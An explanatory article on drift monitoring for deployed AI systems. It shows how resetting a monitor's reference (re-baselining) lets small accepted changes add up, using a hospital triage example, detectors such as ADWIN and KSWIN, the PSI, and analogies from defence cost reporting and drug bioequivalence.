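# Re-baselining and baseline creep in monitoring AI systems for drift

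## What does a drift monitor compare against, and what does it mean to re-baseline?

Drift monitoring checks whether an AI system in use, or the data it receives, has changed since some earlier point. Models need these checks because they learn from data gathered at one time and then run on later data, and people, instruments and working habits change in between. Developers also change the models themselves, sometimes every month. Each check compares the present with a record of an earlier state, which engineers call the reference or the baseline.

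Re-baselining means replacing a monitor's reference with a newer one. There are often good reasons to do this, since references go out of date. Baseline creep is the growing distance between a system's current state and the state that people originally examined. It can happen when every comparison starts from the last accepted state, because changes that looked harmless at each reset can add up to a large one.

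### The parts of a monitor

Suppose a hospital's safety team assesses a triage classifier in January. The classifier is a model that sorts arriving emergency patients into those who need urgent attention and those who can wait. The team runs it on a stored test set of past cases with known outcomes and measures a sensitivity of 0.90, meaning that it flags 90 of every 100 patients who needed urgent care. The hospital accepts the model on that evidence, and the supplier then delivers an updated version every month.

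Between updates the hospital monitors one input feature, the patient's age. It would rather track sensitivity, but the labels showing which of this week's patients needed urgent care come late. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI models, recommends the same compromise of monitoring proxies such as input statistics and periodically re-testing the model on data from new patients.

Suppose 20% of January's patients were 75 or older. That figure is the reference. The patients of the past week form the current window, and 26% of them are 75 or older. The monitor turns the difference into a drift score. One common choice, the total variation distance, adds up the absolute differences between the shares in each age group and halves the sum. With two groups that gives ½(|0.26 − 0.20| + |0.74 − 0.80|) = 0.06. If the hospital has set its threshold at 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm.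 Somebody then investigates, retrains the model, withdraws it or decides nothing is wrong.

Published detectors differ more in their statistics than in this outline. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) define drift in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* as a change in the distribution that generates the data, and they break detection into four stages. A detector selects the data to compare, builds a summary such as a histogram, computes a dissimilarity, and converts the result to a usable scale, often the p-value of a statistical test. How to respond to an alarm gets less attention. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) complain in *The Window Dilemma* that researchers seldom discuss what an alarm means for the system as a whole. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) is an exception. It uses the monitoring signals to estimate the type of drift and picks an intervention to match.

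Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. It is abrupt when one distribution suddenly replaces another, as when a neighbouring emergency department closes overnight. It is incremental when the data pass through intermediate states, as when the local population slowly ages. It is gradual when old and new distributions coexist for a while and the new one supplies a growing share of the data, as when wards switch one by one to a new laboratory analyser. It is recurring when an earlier distribution returns, as it does every influenza season. One-off outliers do not count as drift. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) note in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* that neighbouring states in incremental drift may be indistinguishable even though the first and last can be told apart, which matters a good deal for baseline creep.

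Hinder and colleagues distinguish virtual drift, a change in the inputs, from real drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. An age monitor can miss real drift. For example, a new clinical guideline could change which patients count as urgent while patients' ages stayed the same, and the hospital's monitor would not raise an alert.

### What can serve as the reference

In research on data streams, the reference is usually a data distribution. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends taking the reference from the training data or a representative validation set. The reference sample may stay fixed, slide along behind the current window or change length, and this choice partly determines whether a test finds drift. Gower-Winter and colleagues illustrate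 this with a stream of numbers whose average rises in small steps. An analyst tests for drift by splitting the stream into an earlier and a later part, and how much the two parts differ depends on where the split falls. The researchers conclude that drift detection is ill-posed, since in practice nobody has the true distributions to check an alarm against. One can accept that the choice of reference affects the result without accepting this broader conclusion.

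A model version's behaviour can also serve as the reference. Here the inputs stay the same and the comparison is between the outputs of two versions. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems safely, gives a simple statistic for it:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

where gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses for request x, for instance answering, abstaining or escalating to a human. D is the share of requests for which the outcome changes between one version and the next. In the hospital, suppose that February's classifier catches 20 urgent patients whom January's missed, and misses 20 whom January's caught. Sensitivity stays at 0.90, yet 40 patients get a different verdict. *RADE* treats a nonzero D as a reason to inspect those cases and not as a failure in itself, because an update may change outcomes for the better. Note the subscripts, though. The statistic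 compares consecutive versions, so its reference moves forward with every release unless somebody also runs the comparison with the first one.

For that longer comparison, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) requires a stored baseline version to remain executable, so that engineers can re-run at least a sample of the old tests on it. If the old release now fails tests that it used to pass, something in the test setup has probably changed, and a poor score for the new release is hard to interpret. The paper advises blocking the new release until someone understands the cause.

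An acceptance criterion is the condition that a system or an update must meet before people put it into use or keep it there. One example is "sensitivity of at least 0.90 on January's test set". Another is "no worse than the version now in use", where the reference moves because each accepted update becomes the comparator for the next. *BRIDGE* (2026), a study of updates to clinical models, examines a rule of this second kind, which accepts a candidate whenever its validation score beats the current model's. To find out how often the rule accepts updates that are no real improvement, the study scores every accepted update on a "locked reference", data set aside from the start. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, uses both a moving and a fixed comparator. An update must beat the current version on at least one declared objective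 and stay within a set margin of a fixed earlier version on every ability the operator has chosen to protect.

People can reset any of these references without changing the others. The hospital could replace January's ages with June's without changing the classifier. It could start comparing each version's verdicts with May's instead of January's. It could lower the required sensitivity, or keep the number and switch to an easier test set, which has much the same effect. A log entry that reads "baseline updated" could refer to any of these changes, and their risks are very different. Replacing the ages silences an alarm about the patients, while lowering the required sensitivity means the hospital will accept more missed emergencies.

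### Why people re-baseline

The term "re-baselining" was used in project management before it was used in machine learning. A project's baseline is its approved cost, schedule and performance goals, and re-baselining means changing them. *Information Technology* (2008), a review of federal computing projects by the US Government Accountability Office, notes that agencies can do this for valid reasons but can also use it to mask overruns and delays. Re-baselining an AI monitor can likewise be justified or mask problems.

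The most common valid reason to re-baseline is that the world has changed. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, lists changes in disease prevalence, new treatment protocols and different laboratory hardware among the things that can make a hospital model's predictions fail. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found such changes in the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, including shifts in demographics, admission sources and critical laboratory tests. Updating the model when the monitor detected drift significantly improved its performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. This is good evidence for updating models, but it doesn't show that discarding the old reference is safe. Updating the model and discarding the reference are separate decisions, although they often happen together.

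Sometimes the old reference stops being informative. If a hospital starts admitting a kind of patient it never saw before, new data will be far from a January baseline every week, and the repeated alarms will provide no new information. *What Changed?* (2026) accounts for this case. When old and new data barely overlap, its detector does not classify the type of drift, and the recommended step is to collect more data or reset the reference.

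The other reason to re-baseline is that the system has improved. A version of the classifier that catches 95 of every 100 urgent patients will correctly disagree with January's version on some of them. If the hospital kept January's verdicts as its standard of correct behaviour, it would count every newly caught patient as a deviation.

Re-baselining can require a person's approval or happen automatically. The *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) includes an algorithm that does it automatically. It compares each new window of data with a reference window. When it detects drift, it replaces the oldest samples in the reference with the new window and retrains the model. The data that set off the alarm thus become part of the baseline for the next comparison. This does no harm in a benchmark, particularly as this one reports results both with and without retraining. In a deployed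 system, the same algorithm would change the reference after every alarm with no person involved.

### What a reset removes

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) gives a clear example from weapons procurement. The US Department of Defense reported costs to Congress by comparing each programme's latest estimate with its most recent approved baseline. GAO wrote that rebaselining therefore "resets the measurement of cost growth to zero". For the F/A-22 fighter, the department reported that unit cost had fallen by 0.33% in the four months since the latest baseline, but not that it had risen by 72% over 143 months. GAO thought new baselines were useful for management once the old goals were out of reach, but it objected to the omission of the longer-term change and asked the department to report the full history as well.

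In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2006, Congress added the original baseline as a second point of comparison in the law on cost overruns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*. A programme is now in "critical" breach if its unit cost rises 25% above the current baseline or 50% above the original one. Managers can still re-baseline, but they can no longer avoid a breach by doing so.

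The hospital has the same problem the department once had if it checks each monthly update only against the month before. January's 0.90 may still be on file, but no decision depends on it, and small losses can add up without any update failing a check. Lonkar describes the same hazard in AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and tools, where repeated local improvements can hide a decline from an earlier baseline. Lonkar concludes that changing the reference needs its own evidence and is not "an administrative reset". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) reports a simulation in which comparing only with the latest approved model left the final model significantly worse than the first.

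Losing the January baseline also weakens the safety case that allowed the classifier into use. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The evidence comes from the system that people assessed, so the argument holds only while the system in use and its environment still resemble the ones they assessed.

This matters in practice in England, where the manufacturer of a health IT system must give the deploying hospital its clinical safety case report, according to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*. In the example, that report describes January's classifier. If the hospital re-baselines its monitor on June's data, the absence of alerts in July is evidence that July resembles June, but the safety case report still describes the classifier as it was in January. Engineers in older safety-critical industries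 know this problem well. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid warn that a seemingly harmless change, such as a minor shift in how operators behave, can seriously damage the original safety argument.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, call the slow version of this "practical drift" and give the example of an aircraft that uses a neural network to taxi itself along a runway. To move more traffic on clear, dry days, operators might let it stray a little further from the centreline than the safety case permits. Nothing bad happens, so nobody regards the looser limit as a violation, and the operators may then loosen another safeguard. The aircraft appears to be running safely while the risk rises above the level the regulator approved. Denney and Pai propose continuing to measure the risk in operation against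 that approved level.

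## How do fixed, sliding and adaptive reference windows work?

A drift monitor can measure the distance from the approved state only if it still holds data from that state. Many don't, because their algorithms routinely replace old data with new. Hinder and colleagues sort detectors by which data they keep. In every method they tabulate, the current window slides so that it always contains the latest data, but the reference window differs between methods.

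A fixed window holds the same sample until a reset. A growing window keeps its starting point and adds new data as they arrive. A sliding window keeps its length and moves forward behind the current window. Some detectors store no old data and instead rely on a model trained on them. One such model is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct its training data. It reconstructs unfamiliar data badly, so a rising reconstruction error suggests drift.

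In the hospital, the reference could be fixed (January's ages), growing (all ages from January to last week), sliding (the ages of the previous four weeks), or an autoencoder trained on January's records. Suppose the share of patients aged 75 or over climbs steadily from 20% to 30% during the year. By late December, the fixed reference gives a gap of ten percentage points. The growing reference gives five, because it averages the whole year, and the sliding one gives less than one. With the autoencoder, the result depends on when engineers last retrained it. Retraining it on June's patients replaces the reference even if nobody changes the monitor's settings.

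Most detectors in the survey use a sliding reference. An adaptive window grows while the data look stable, and the algorithm cuts off its oldest part when they don't.

### From two windows to an alarm

The first of the survey's four stages is to collect the windows, and the second is to describe them. Counting patients in bins works well for age alone, but the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features with five bins each give almost ten million combinations, far more than the hospital has patients. Other methods therefore let a decision tree choose the bins, look at each patient's nearest neighbours, or compute the similarity between every pair of patients.

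In the third stage, a detector that uses bins can compute the total variation distance, as the hospital does. A detector that uses pairwise similarities often computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average similarity between patients in the same window with the average similarity between patients in different windows. If both windows come from the same population, these averages should be about equal.

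The raw number is hard to interpret before the fourth stage, normalisation, because two samples from an unchanged population also differ by chance. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. If 20% of patients in one window and 26% in the other are 75 or older, the p-value is about 0.3 with 100 patients in each window and about 0.02 with 500. When no formula is available, a permutation test estimates the p-value by pooling the patients, repeatedly splitting them at random into two new windows, and counting how often the new windows differ at least as much as the real ones.

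No choice at these stages removes the need for data. Hinder and colleagues point out that the sample needed to detect a difference grows without limit as the difference shrinks, so any detector will miss some drift. They concentrate on controlling false alarms, partly because missing a very mild drift usually does less harm. That is reasonable for a single mild drift, but less reassuring when several occur in the same direction and the reference moves after each one.

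### A fixed reference that resets after each alarm

Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004), in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, describe a scheme with two windows:

1. Fill the reference window with the first points after the last detected change, and the current window with the points that follow.
2. When a new point arrives, slide the current window forward by one and leave the reference where it is.
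3. Compute the distance between the windows. If it exceeds a threshold, report a change.
4. Clear both windows and return to step 1, starting from the present moment.

The algorithm runs several pairs of windows side by side. Short windows detect sudden, large changes, while long ones detect smaller changes that last. When any pair raises an alarm, the algorithm clears all the windows.

To measure distance, the scheme looks only at a chosen family 𝒜 of sets, such as all age ranges:

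d(P, P′) = 2 · max |P(A) − P′(A)|, taken over the sets A in 𝒜

Here P(A) is the share of the data that falls in A. (For infinite families the maximum becomes a supremum.) Kifer and colleagues consider total variation too sensitive because it covers every possible set. It would register a difference between two distributions even if they differed only on numbers whose ninth decimal is a 5. Restricting the sets also makes the result more useful, because the set with the largest difference describes the change. The hospital would learn that the share of patients between 75 and 90 has risen, rather than just getting a score.

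The detector runs a new test with every arriving point, so on a long enough stream, chance alone will eventually produce an alarm. The paper therefore sets the threshold to limit the probability of a false alarm within the first n points to a chosen p. Because the detector uses rank-based statistics, the largest distance it computes on n points without a change has the same probability distribution for any continuous data, and the same threshold works for all such data. To find it, an engineer can shuffle the numbers 1 to n many times, run the detector on each shuffle, record the largest distance each time, and choose the threshold that only a fraction p of the shuffles exceed.

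In the paper's experiments, each stream had two million points and 99 changes, one every 20,000 points. When the changes altered the width of a uniform distribution, the best statistic at the stricter threshold detected 86 of them on time, and its other 13 reports were late or false. Small changes to a normal distribution were much harder to detect. The mean started at 50 and the standard deviation at 5, and each change moved both by at most 0.6. At the same threshold, each statistic detected no more than 16 of the 99 changes on time and gave another 16 to 31 reports that were late or false. Streams without changes produced fewer than two false alarms on average, so most of the late or false reports were probably late detections. A fixed reference window makes late detection possible because it keeps the old data until an alarm, so a second small change in the same direction widens the gap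 between the reference and the current data.

The paper calls it crucial to keep the reference fixed, "so that we always maintain a reference to the original distribution". But "original" means the distribution just after the last alarm. Step 4 re-baselines automatically, and the algorithm doesn't check whether the new state is acceptable or even stable. Suppose the hospital's share of older patients rises slowly from 20% to 29%, with an alarm threshold of five points. Ignoring random variation, the alarm goes off just above 25%. The algorithm then builds a new reference from patients in the middle of the transition, and the remaining four points raise no alarm. The log shows one change of about five points, although the share rose by nine.

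### Sliding two-sample tests

KSWIN (Kolmogorov–Smirnov windowing) uses a reference that moves with the data. It comes from *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* (2020). According to *From XAI to MLOps* (2024), the detector keeps a window of the latest n points. It compares the cumulative distribution of the newest r points with that of r points drawn at random from the older part of the window. If the data are patients' ages, the detector finds the age at which the share of patients at or below it differs most between the two samples.

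Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give the alarm condition as

largest gap > √(−ln α / r)

where α is the significance level. With α = 0.01 and r = 100, the gap must exceed 0.21. A rise from 20% to 26% in the share of patients aged 75 or over gives a gap of 0.06 at that point of the age scale, nowhere near enough. To detect a gap of that size the hospital would need about 1,280 patients in each sample.

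The test needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It suits abrupt changes because, soon after a jump, the newest points all come from the new distribution and most older ones do not. Once n further points have arrived, the window contains only data from the new distribution, and the test can no longer detect the change. A lasting change therefore produces alarms for a limited period, and someone who opens the dashboard later will see none.

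The main weakness is slow change, because the comparison never reaches back more than n points and the difference over that span may be too small to detect. *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* describes another weakness with recurring drift. If the sampling happens to match the cycle, both samples can contain the same phase every time, and the test finds no difference even though the stream keeps changing.

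### ADWIN's cut rule

KSWIN's user has to choose n, which amounts to guessing how fast the data will change. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents ADWIN (for "adaptive windowing"), which removes that guess by letting the data determine the length of the window. In practice the stream is often a model's record of errors, with 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, but ADWIN accepts any numbers between 0 and 1.

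ADWIN adds each new value to its window W and then considers the ways of splitting W into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. It drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than

√( ln(4/δ′) / (2m) ), with m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

The number m acts as an effective sample size. It is always smaller than the length of the shorter part, so a handful of unusual new values cannot easily cause a cut. In this formula, m is half the harmonic mean of the two lengths, although Khan and Sadaoui call it the harmonic mean. A programmer who used the full harmonic mean would get a threshold about 30% too low.

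The user chooses δ, the tolerated probability of a false cut at each step. Because ADWIN tests many splits, it uses a smaller probability for each one, δ′ = δ/|W|, where |W| is the number of values in the window. Khan and Sadaoui's formula uses the equivalent ln(4|W|/δ) instead of ln(4/δ′).

The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If all values are independent and have the same mean, the probability that the two averages differ by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). Setting ε to the threshold makes this bound δ′/2. There are fewer than |W| splits, so the probability that any of them causes a false cut is below δ.

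Suppose δ = 0.002 and the stream has a 1 for each patient aged 75 or over. If the share of 1s has been 20% for 10,000 patients and jumps to 26%, ADWIN needs about 3,100 patients after the jump to cut the window, again ignoring random variation. It then drops the old data, and the monitor stops raising alarms. ADWIN's strengths are that it builds up a large reference during long stable periods, which makes it sensitive to small changes, and that it soon stops mixing old data with new after a jump.

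### ADWIN on a slow trend

Now let the share climb steadily from 20% to 40% over 100,000 patients, a rise of α = 0.000002 per patient. On a straight line, the averages of the older and newer parts differ by α|W|/2 wherever the split falls. The threshold is lowest for a split in the middle, where m = |W|/4. ADWIN therefore makes its first cut there, when

α|W|/2 > √( 2·ln(4|W|/δ) / |W| )

This happens when the window reaches about 33,000 patients. ADWIN drops the older half and keeps 16,500. After another 16,500 patients arrive, the window is back at 33,000 and ADWIN drops the older half again.

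| Patients so far | Current share aged 75+ | Gap between the halves at the cut | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33,000 | 26.6% | 3.3 points | 6.6 points |
| 49,500 | 29.9% | 3.3 points | 9.9 points |
| 66,000 | 33.2% | 3.3 points | 13.2 points |
| 82,500 | 36.5% | 3.3 points | 16.5 points |
| 99,000 | 39.8% | 3.3 points | 19.8 points |

The share of older patients nearly doubles, but ADWIN detects this as five modest gaps of the same size. The first cut removes the earliest patients from the window, so no later test can include them. An implementation that removes only the oldest values, a few at a time, until every split passes the test would make smaller and more frequent cuts, but its window would still follow the increase.

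ADWIN still does better here than a sliding reference with a short lag, which might raise no alarm. ADWIN's window keeps growing until the trend is detectable. If the slope is halved, the first cut comes after about 53,000 patients and a rise of 5.3 points. Someone who saw the table's five alarms together, all in the same direction, could also infer that the changes were accumulating, but ADWIN has no step that adds them up.

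### What the benchmarks reward

In published comparisons, these detectors trade off speed against false alarms, and their results depend heavily on the test setup. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested ADWIN, CUSUM and DDM on a stream with gradual drift. CUSUM adds up deviations over time, and DDM checks for a rise in the error rate. All three took a predictive model's errors as input, and the researchers repeated the test with three different models.

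With a naive Bayes classifier, ADWIN detected drift after 518 data points on average, compared with 2,858 for CUSUM and 2,689 for DDM. It also missed the fewest drifts, 40% compared with 60% for CUSUM and 70% for DDM. But it raised false alarms more often, one every 9,728 points, compared with one every 91,195 for CUSUM and one every 238,456 for DDM. DDM had the best score on a metric that combines all three measures. With a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that learns from streams, CUSUM came first and DDM came last.

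Their main benchmark covers ten detectors, 16 datasets and nine settings of a simple purpose-built model. Most detectors did worse on gradual drift than on abrupt drift, because gradual drift never causes a sudden drop in performance.

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove existing drift, then inserted four kinds of change, each in abrupt and gradual versions. SEED, STEPD and ABCD performed best. Tuning a detector's settings on the six datasets it wasn't being tested on gave significantly better results than using the defaults.

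Khan and Sadaoui evaluated 15 methods by letting each trigger or guide retraining and then measuring how well the resulting classifier predicted. They used the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The six window-based detectors scored almost the same. With a Hoeffding tree, KSWIN averaged 0.61 on abrupt drift and 0.59 on gradual drift, and ADWIN averaged 0.60 on both. The adaptive random forest, which keeps replacing its weaker trees, reached 0.94 on both. KSWIN's four scores on the real datasets look poor, but they are identical to those of an unrelated detector in another table, which may be a copying error.

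Detectors that tie on this measure may not be equally good at finding drift. Cerqueira and colleagues note that judging a detector by the retrained model's performance mixes up the detector's quality with the model's ability to adapt.

For baseline creep, the benchmarks' scoring rules matter more than their rankings. Both benchmarks that score alarms directly give each drift a limited period in which an alarm counts as correct. Iovine and colleagues excuse repeated alarms within that period, and any alarm outside such a period counts as false. A monitor that kept comparing new data with the original reference would continue to raise alarms after the period ended, and would score badly even though the data had changed. The rules therefore favour detectors that drop the old reference soon after a change. This makes sense for deciding when to retrain, but much less for showing how far a system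 has moved from its approved state.

The benchmarks also provide little evidence about the slowest changes. Cerqueira and colleagues leave out incremental drift, and their shuffling removes any slow trend the real data contained. Iovine and colleagues include incremental streams, but they too score alarms against marked drift points.

### Moving and fixed references on real and synthetic streams

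In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) used both a fixed and a moving reference. For the moving reference, they compared each window of 5,000 points with the 5,000 points before it, advancing 1,000 points at a time through synthetic streams with three known change points each. In three of the four stream families they plotted, the p-value of an MMD test fell below 0.05 around each change and stayed high in between. The alarms therefore marked when each change happened, but between changes the test did not show that the stream differed from its beginning.

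The fixed-reference test used a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol's recommendation system, divided into 50 consecutive buckets that were each compared with the same reference sample. Nobody knew where the real data had drifted, so the test used artificial labels and changed the labelling rule 60% of the way through. In the strong version of the sudden change, the new rule altered roughly a quarter of the labels from then on.

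A faster variant of the MMD test raised the alarm in 20 of the 21 buckets from the change onwards and in 1 of the 29 before it. Its score had a correlation of 0.95 with the size of the change. When the drift came and went, the test raised the alarm in 10 of the 12 affected buckets and 1 of the 38 others. A fixed reference can thus show both when a system has left its old state and when it has returned.

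It did not help with very small changes, and the same test detected none of the affected buckets when the new rule altered fewer than 0.6% of the labels overall. Another test had the opposite problem and raised the alarm in all 50 buckets. It checked each column separately, and identifier columns differed between the reference and every bucket by about 0.20, while the inserted drift produced a gap of only 0.06. The researchers suspect that their sampling method contributed. If the reference sample differs from ordinary data for an irrelevant reason, every later comparison includes that difference.

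These two experiments do not isolate the effect of the reference, because the data and some of the tests also differ. An ordinary MMD test did best on the synthetic streams but raised false alarms in 98% of the unaffected Trendyol buckets. However, the alarm persists because the reference is fixed, and it would persist even if the change did no harm.

Suppose a care home opens next to the hospital and the share of patients aged 75 or over settles at 26%. The classifier works equally well for them, so nothing is wrong. But the drift score against January stays at about 0.06, above the threshold, so the alarm stays on. The alarm is correct each week, because the test compares that week's patients with January's and they still differ. The test doesn't account for the safety team's earlier investigation, and collecting more data only makes the result more certain.

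An alarm that never stops can also hide the next change. If the share rose again to 35%, the drift score would go from 0.06 to 0.15, but the alarm would already be on, so only someone who reads the score would notice. A fall from 26% to 14% wouldn't show even in the score, which would stay at 0.06 because both figures are six points from January's.

With a sliding reference or ADWIN, and enough patients to detect the change, the monitor would raise an alarm after the care home opened and later stop. That suits a team that has investigated the change and found it harmless, but the alarm would stop even if nobody had investigated.

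## How can every step pass while the total change keeps growing?

Even if somebody investigates every alarm and correctly concludes each time that the change is too small to matter, the system can still end up far from the state the hospital assessed.

### "Close enough" is not transitive

"Close enough" is not a transitive relation, which is one that carries over from one pair to the next. "Taller than" is transitive, because if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. With the hospital's threshold of five percentage points, a 20% share of older patients is close enough to 24%, and 24% is close enough to 28%, but 20% and 28% are eight points apart.

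Drug makers have the same problem. A company may reformulate a medicine several times and show each time that the new version is bioequivalent to the last, meaning roughly that the body absorbs the same amount. Makers of generics then compare their products with the version on sale. The usual criterion allows a ratio of new to old between 80% and 125%. If each version delivered 10% less than the one before, every comparison would be within the limits, but the third new version would deliver 73% of the original amount.

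*The transitivity of bioequivalence testing* (1996) examined chains of up to six comparisons. When the real differences were small or absent, one could be fairly confident that the second and third new formulations were still bioequivalent to the original, but not the sixth. Confidence also fell as the studies became more powerful, probably because a small study has a wide margin of error, so a product usually passes only if it is very close to its comparator, whereas a large study can pass a product with a real difference nearer the limit. Using more powerful studies at each step therefore doesn't solve the problem. *Dissolution Studies of Generic Medications* reports more failures of transitivity among medicines sold in Argentina, though it measured how they dissolve in the laboratory, not how patients absorb them.

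### From the steps to the total

For some drift scores, the steps at least limit the total. These scores obey the triangle inequality, which means that a direct route is never longer than a detour:

d(P₀, Pₙ) ≤ d(P₀, P₁) + d(P₁, P₂) + … + d(Pₙ₋₁, Pₙ)

P₀ is the assessed reference and P₁ to Pₙ are the later ones. The total variation distance from P₀ to Pₙ is at most the sum of the distances between consecutive references. If the share of older patients goes from 20% to 24% and back, the steps add up to 0.08 but the total change is zero. If it goes from 20% to 24% to 28%, both are 0.08. The total equals the sum of the steps whenever each group's share keeps moving in one direction. A hospital that accepts steps of up to 0.05 and resets its reference twelve times has only limited the total change to 0.60, and every further reset raises that limit.

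The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. It also obeys the triangle inequality. If every patient's value rises by the same amount at each step, the steps add up exactly to the total. The Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities, obeys the inequality too, but its total is always less than the sum of the steps. For thirteen equal shifts of 0.08 standard deviations in a normal distribution, the Hellinger steps add up to 0.37 and the total is 0.36.

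The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another common drift score, gives no such limit. It is the average of ln(P/Q) over data drawn from P, and for two normal distributions with unit variance it equals half the squared difference between their means. A shift of 1.04 in the mean gives a KL divergence of 0.54. If the same shift happens in 13 equal steps, the divergences of the steps add up to 0.042, and with 52 equal steps they add up to 0.010. Resetting the baseline more often therefore brings the sum closer to zero, even though the total shift is the same.

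*Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring from the base model throughout. The KL divergence of a Gemma model from its base version was 3.0, 3.7 and 8.0 after three successive rounds of fine-tuning on different tasks. The second round added only 0.7 to the divergence from the base, but it may have changed the model by much more, because the differences between these figures don't measure the size of each step.

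Some alert rules check the size of each step but not the total change. *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes an alert that goes off when a model's entropy score rises by more than 0.001 nats per step (nats are units of entropy based on natural logarithms). The paper presents this as an advance on static benchmarks, which it says cannot detect gradual decline. But if a model's entropy rose by 0.0009 nats at every step, it would be 0.9 nats higher after 1,000 steps without ever setting off the alert.

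### A year of weekly drift

Suppose the triage classifier also uses blood sodium, and the laboratory's analyser slowly goes out of calibration, which the laboratory's own checks miss. The readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 mmol/L, and their mean rises by 0.08 mmol/L (0.02 standard deviations) a week.

Banks monitor the inputs of their credit models with the population stability index (PSI), which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, define as

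PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

where qⱼ is the share of the reference data in group j and Pⱼ is the share of the current data. The customary reading, which they trace to Lewis, is that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) calls these constants arbitrary. They are also quite tolerant. The share of patients aged 75 or over could rise from 20% to almost 34% before the PSI reached 0.1.

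The PSI is the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. For normal distributions with unit variance, each direction contributes half the squared shift in the mean, so the PSI equals the squared shift. Sorting the readings into groups lowers it slightly. The table compares a monitor that keeps January's data as its reference with one that resets its reference every four weeks.

| Week | Shift since January, in standard deviations | PSI against January | Highest PSI so far with four-weekly resets |
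|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 |
| 16 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.0064 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0064 |
| 52 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 0.0064 |

With the fixed reference, the PSI passes the lower cut-off in week 16 and reaches the upper one in week 25. With resets, the shift never exceeds 0.08 and the PSI stays well below both cut-offs. By December the analyser reads about 4 mmol/L too high. A patient with a sodium level of 132, below the usual lower limit of 135, now appears to have a normal 136, and the classifier may treat that patient as less urgent.

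The final PSI is 169 times the largest one in the reset log, although there were only thirteen four-week steps. The reason is that the PSI squares the total shift:

(s₁ + … + sₙ)² = Σ sᵢ² + 2 Σ sᵢsⱼ (over all pairs i < j)

If all n steps equal s, the squares add up to n·s² and the products to n(n − 1)·s², for a total of n²·s². If the steps go up or down at random, the products cancel on average, leaving about n·s². The same happens if each step affects a different, independent feature and the PSI covers all the features together. Thirteen steps of 0.08 in unrelated directions give a PSI of about 13 × 0.08² ≈ 0.08, which is still below the lower cut-off.

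Two hospitals could therefore have identical logs, each with thirteen entries of 0.0064, even though one is close to its January state and the other is far from it. The PSI measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a log that records only the PSI doesn't show which hospital is far from its January state.

Adding up deviations can reveal a trend only if they are all measured from a fixed baseline. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses the CUSUM method to monitor the gap between groups in how often a model gives them a favourable result. The method adds up any excess over a fixed limit of 0.1 plus a small allowance, and raises an alert when the sum passes 0.1. In the hospital, the weekly deviations from January's mean would add up to more than 27 standard deviations over the year. If the sum restarted from the new mean at each reset, it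 would never exceed 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.20 standard deviations.

### Detecting a step and dismissing it

A four-week shift is small, but a large hospital can detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.08 standard deviations at the 5% significance level, a comparison of means needs

2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.08² ≈ 2,450

patients in each window. Over the year, the hospital would get about ten significant results from thirteen comparisons. Each time, the reviewer would find that mean sodium had risen by 0.3 mmol/L, which is less than the rounding in a report that gives whole numbers, and that the PSI was far below 0.1. Clearing the result would be a reasonable decision.

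The PSI wouldn't help here, because with ten groups and 2,450 patients in each window, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.007, slightly more than the real shift does. Du Pisanie and colleagues report that the value needed for statistical significance depends on the sample size and the number of groups, which the customary cut-offs don't account for.

They also show why reviewers are right not to act on every statistically significant result. In their example, a bank develops a model on 100,000 customers, half of them men. A later sample of the same size is 50.5% male. The test gives a p-value of 0.15%, yet few practitioners would call the population unstable. Their own measure, which reflects effect size rather than sample size, is 0.01, well below their suggested cut-off of 0.1.

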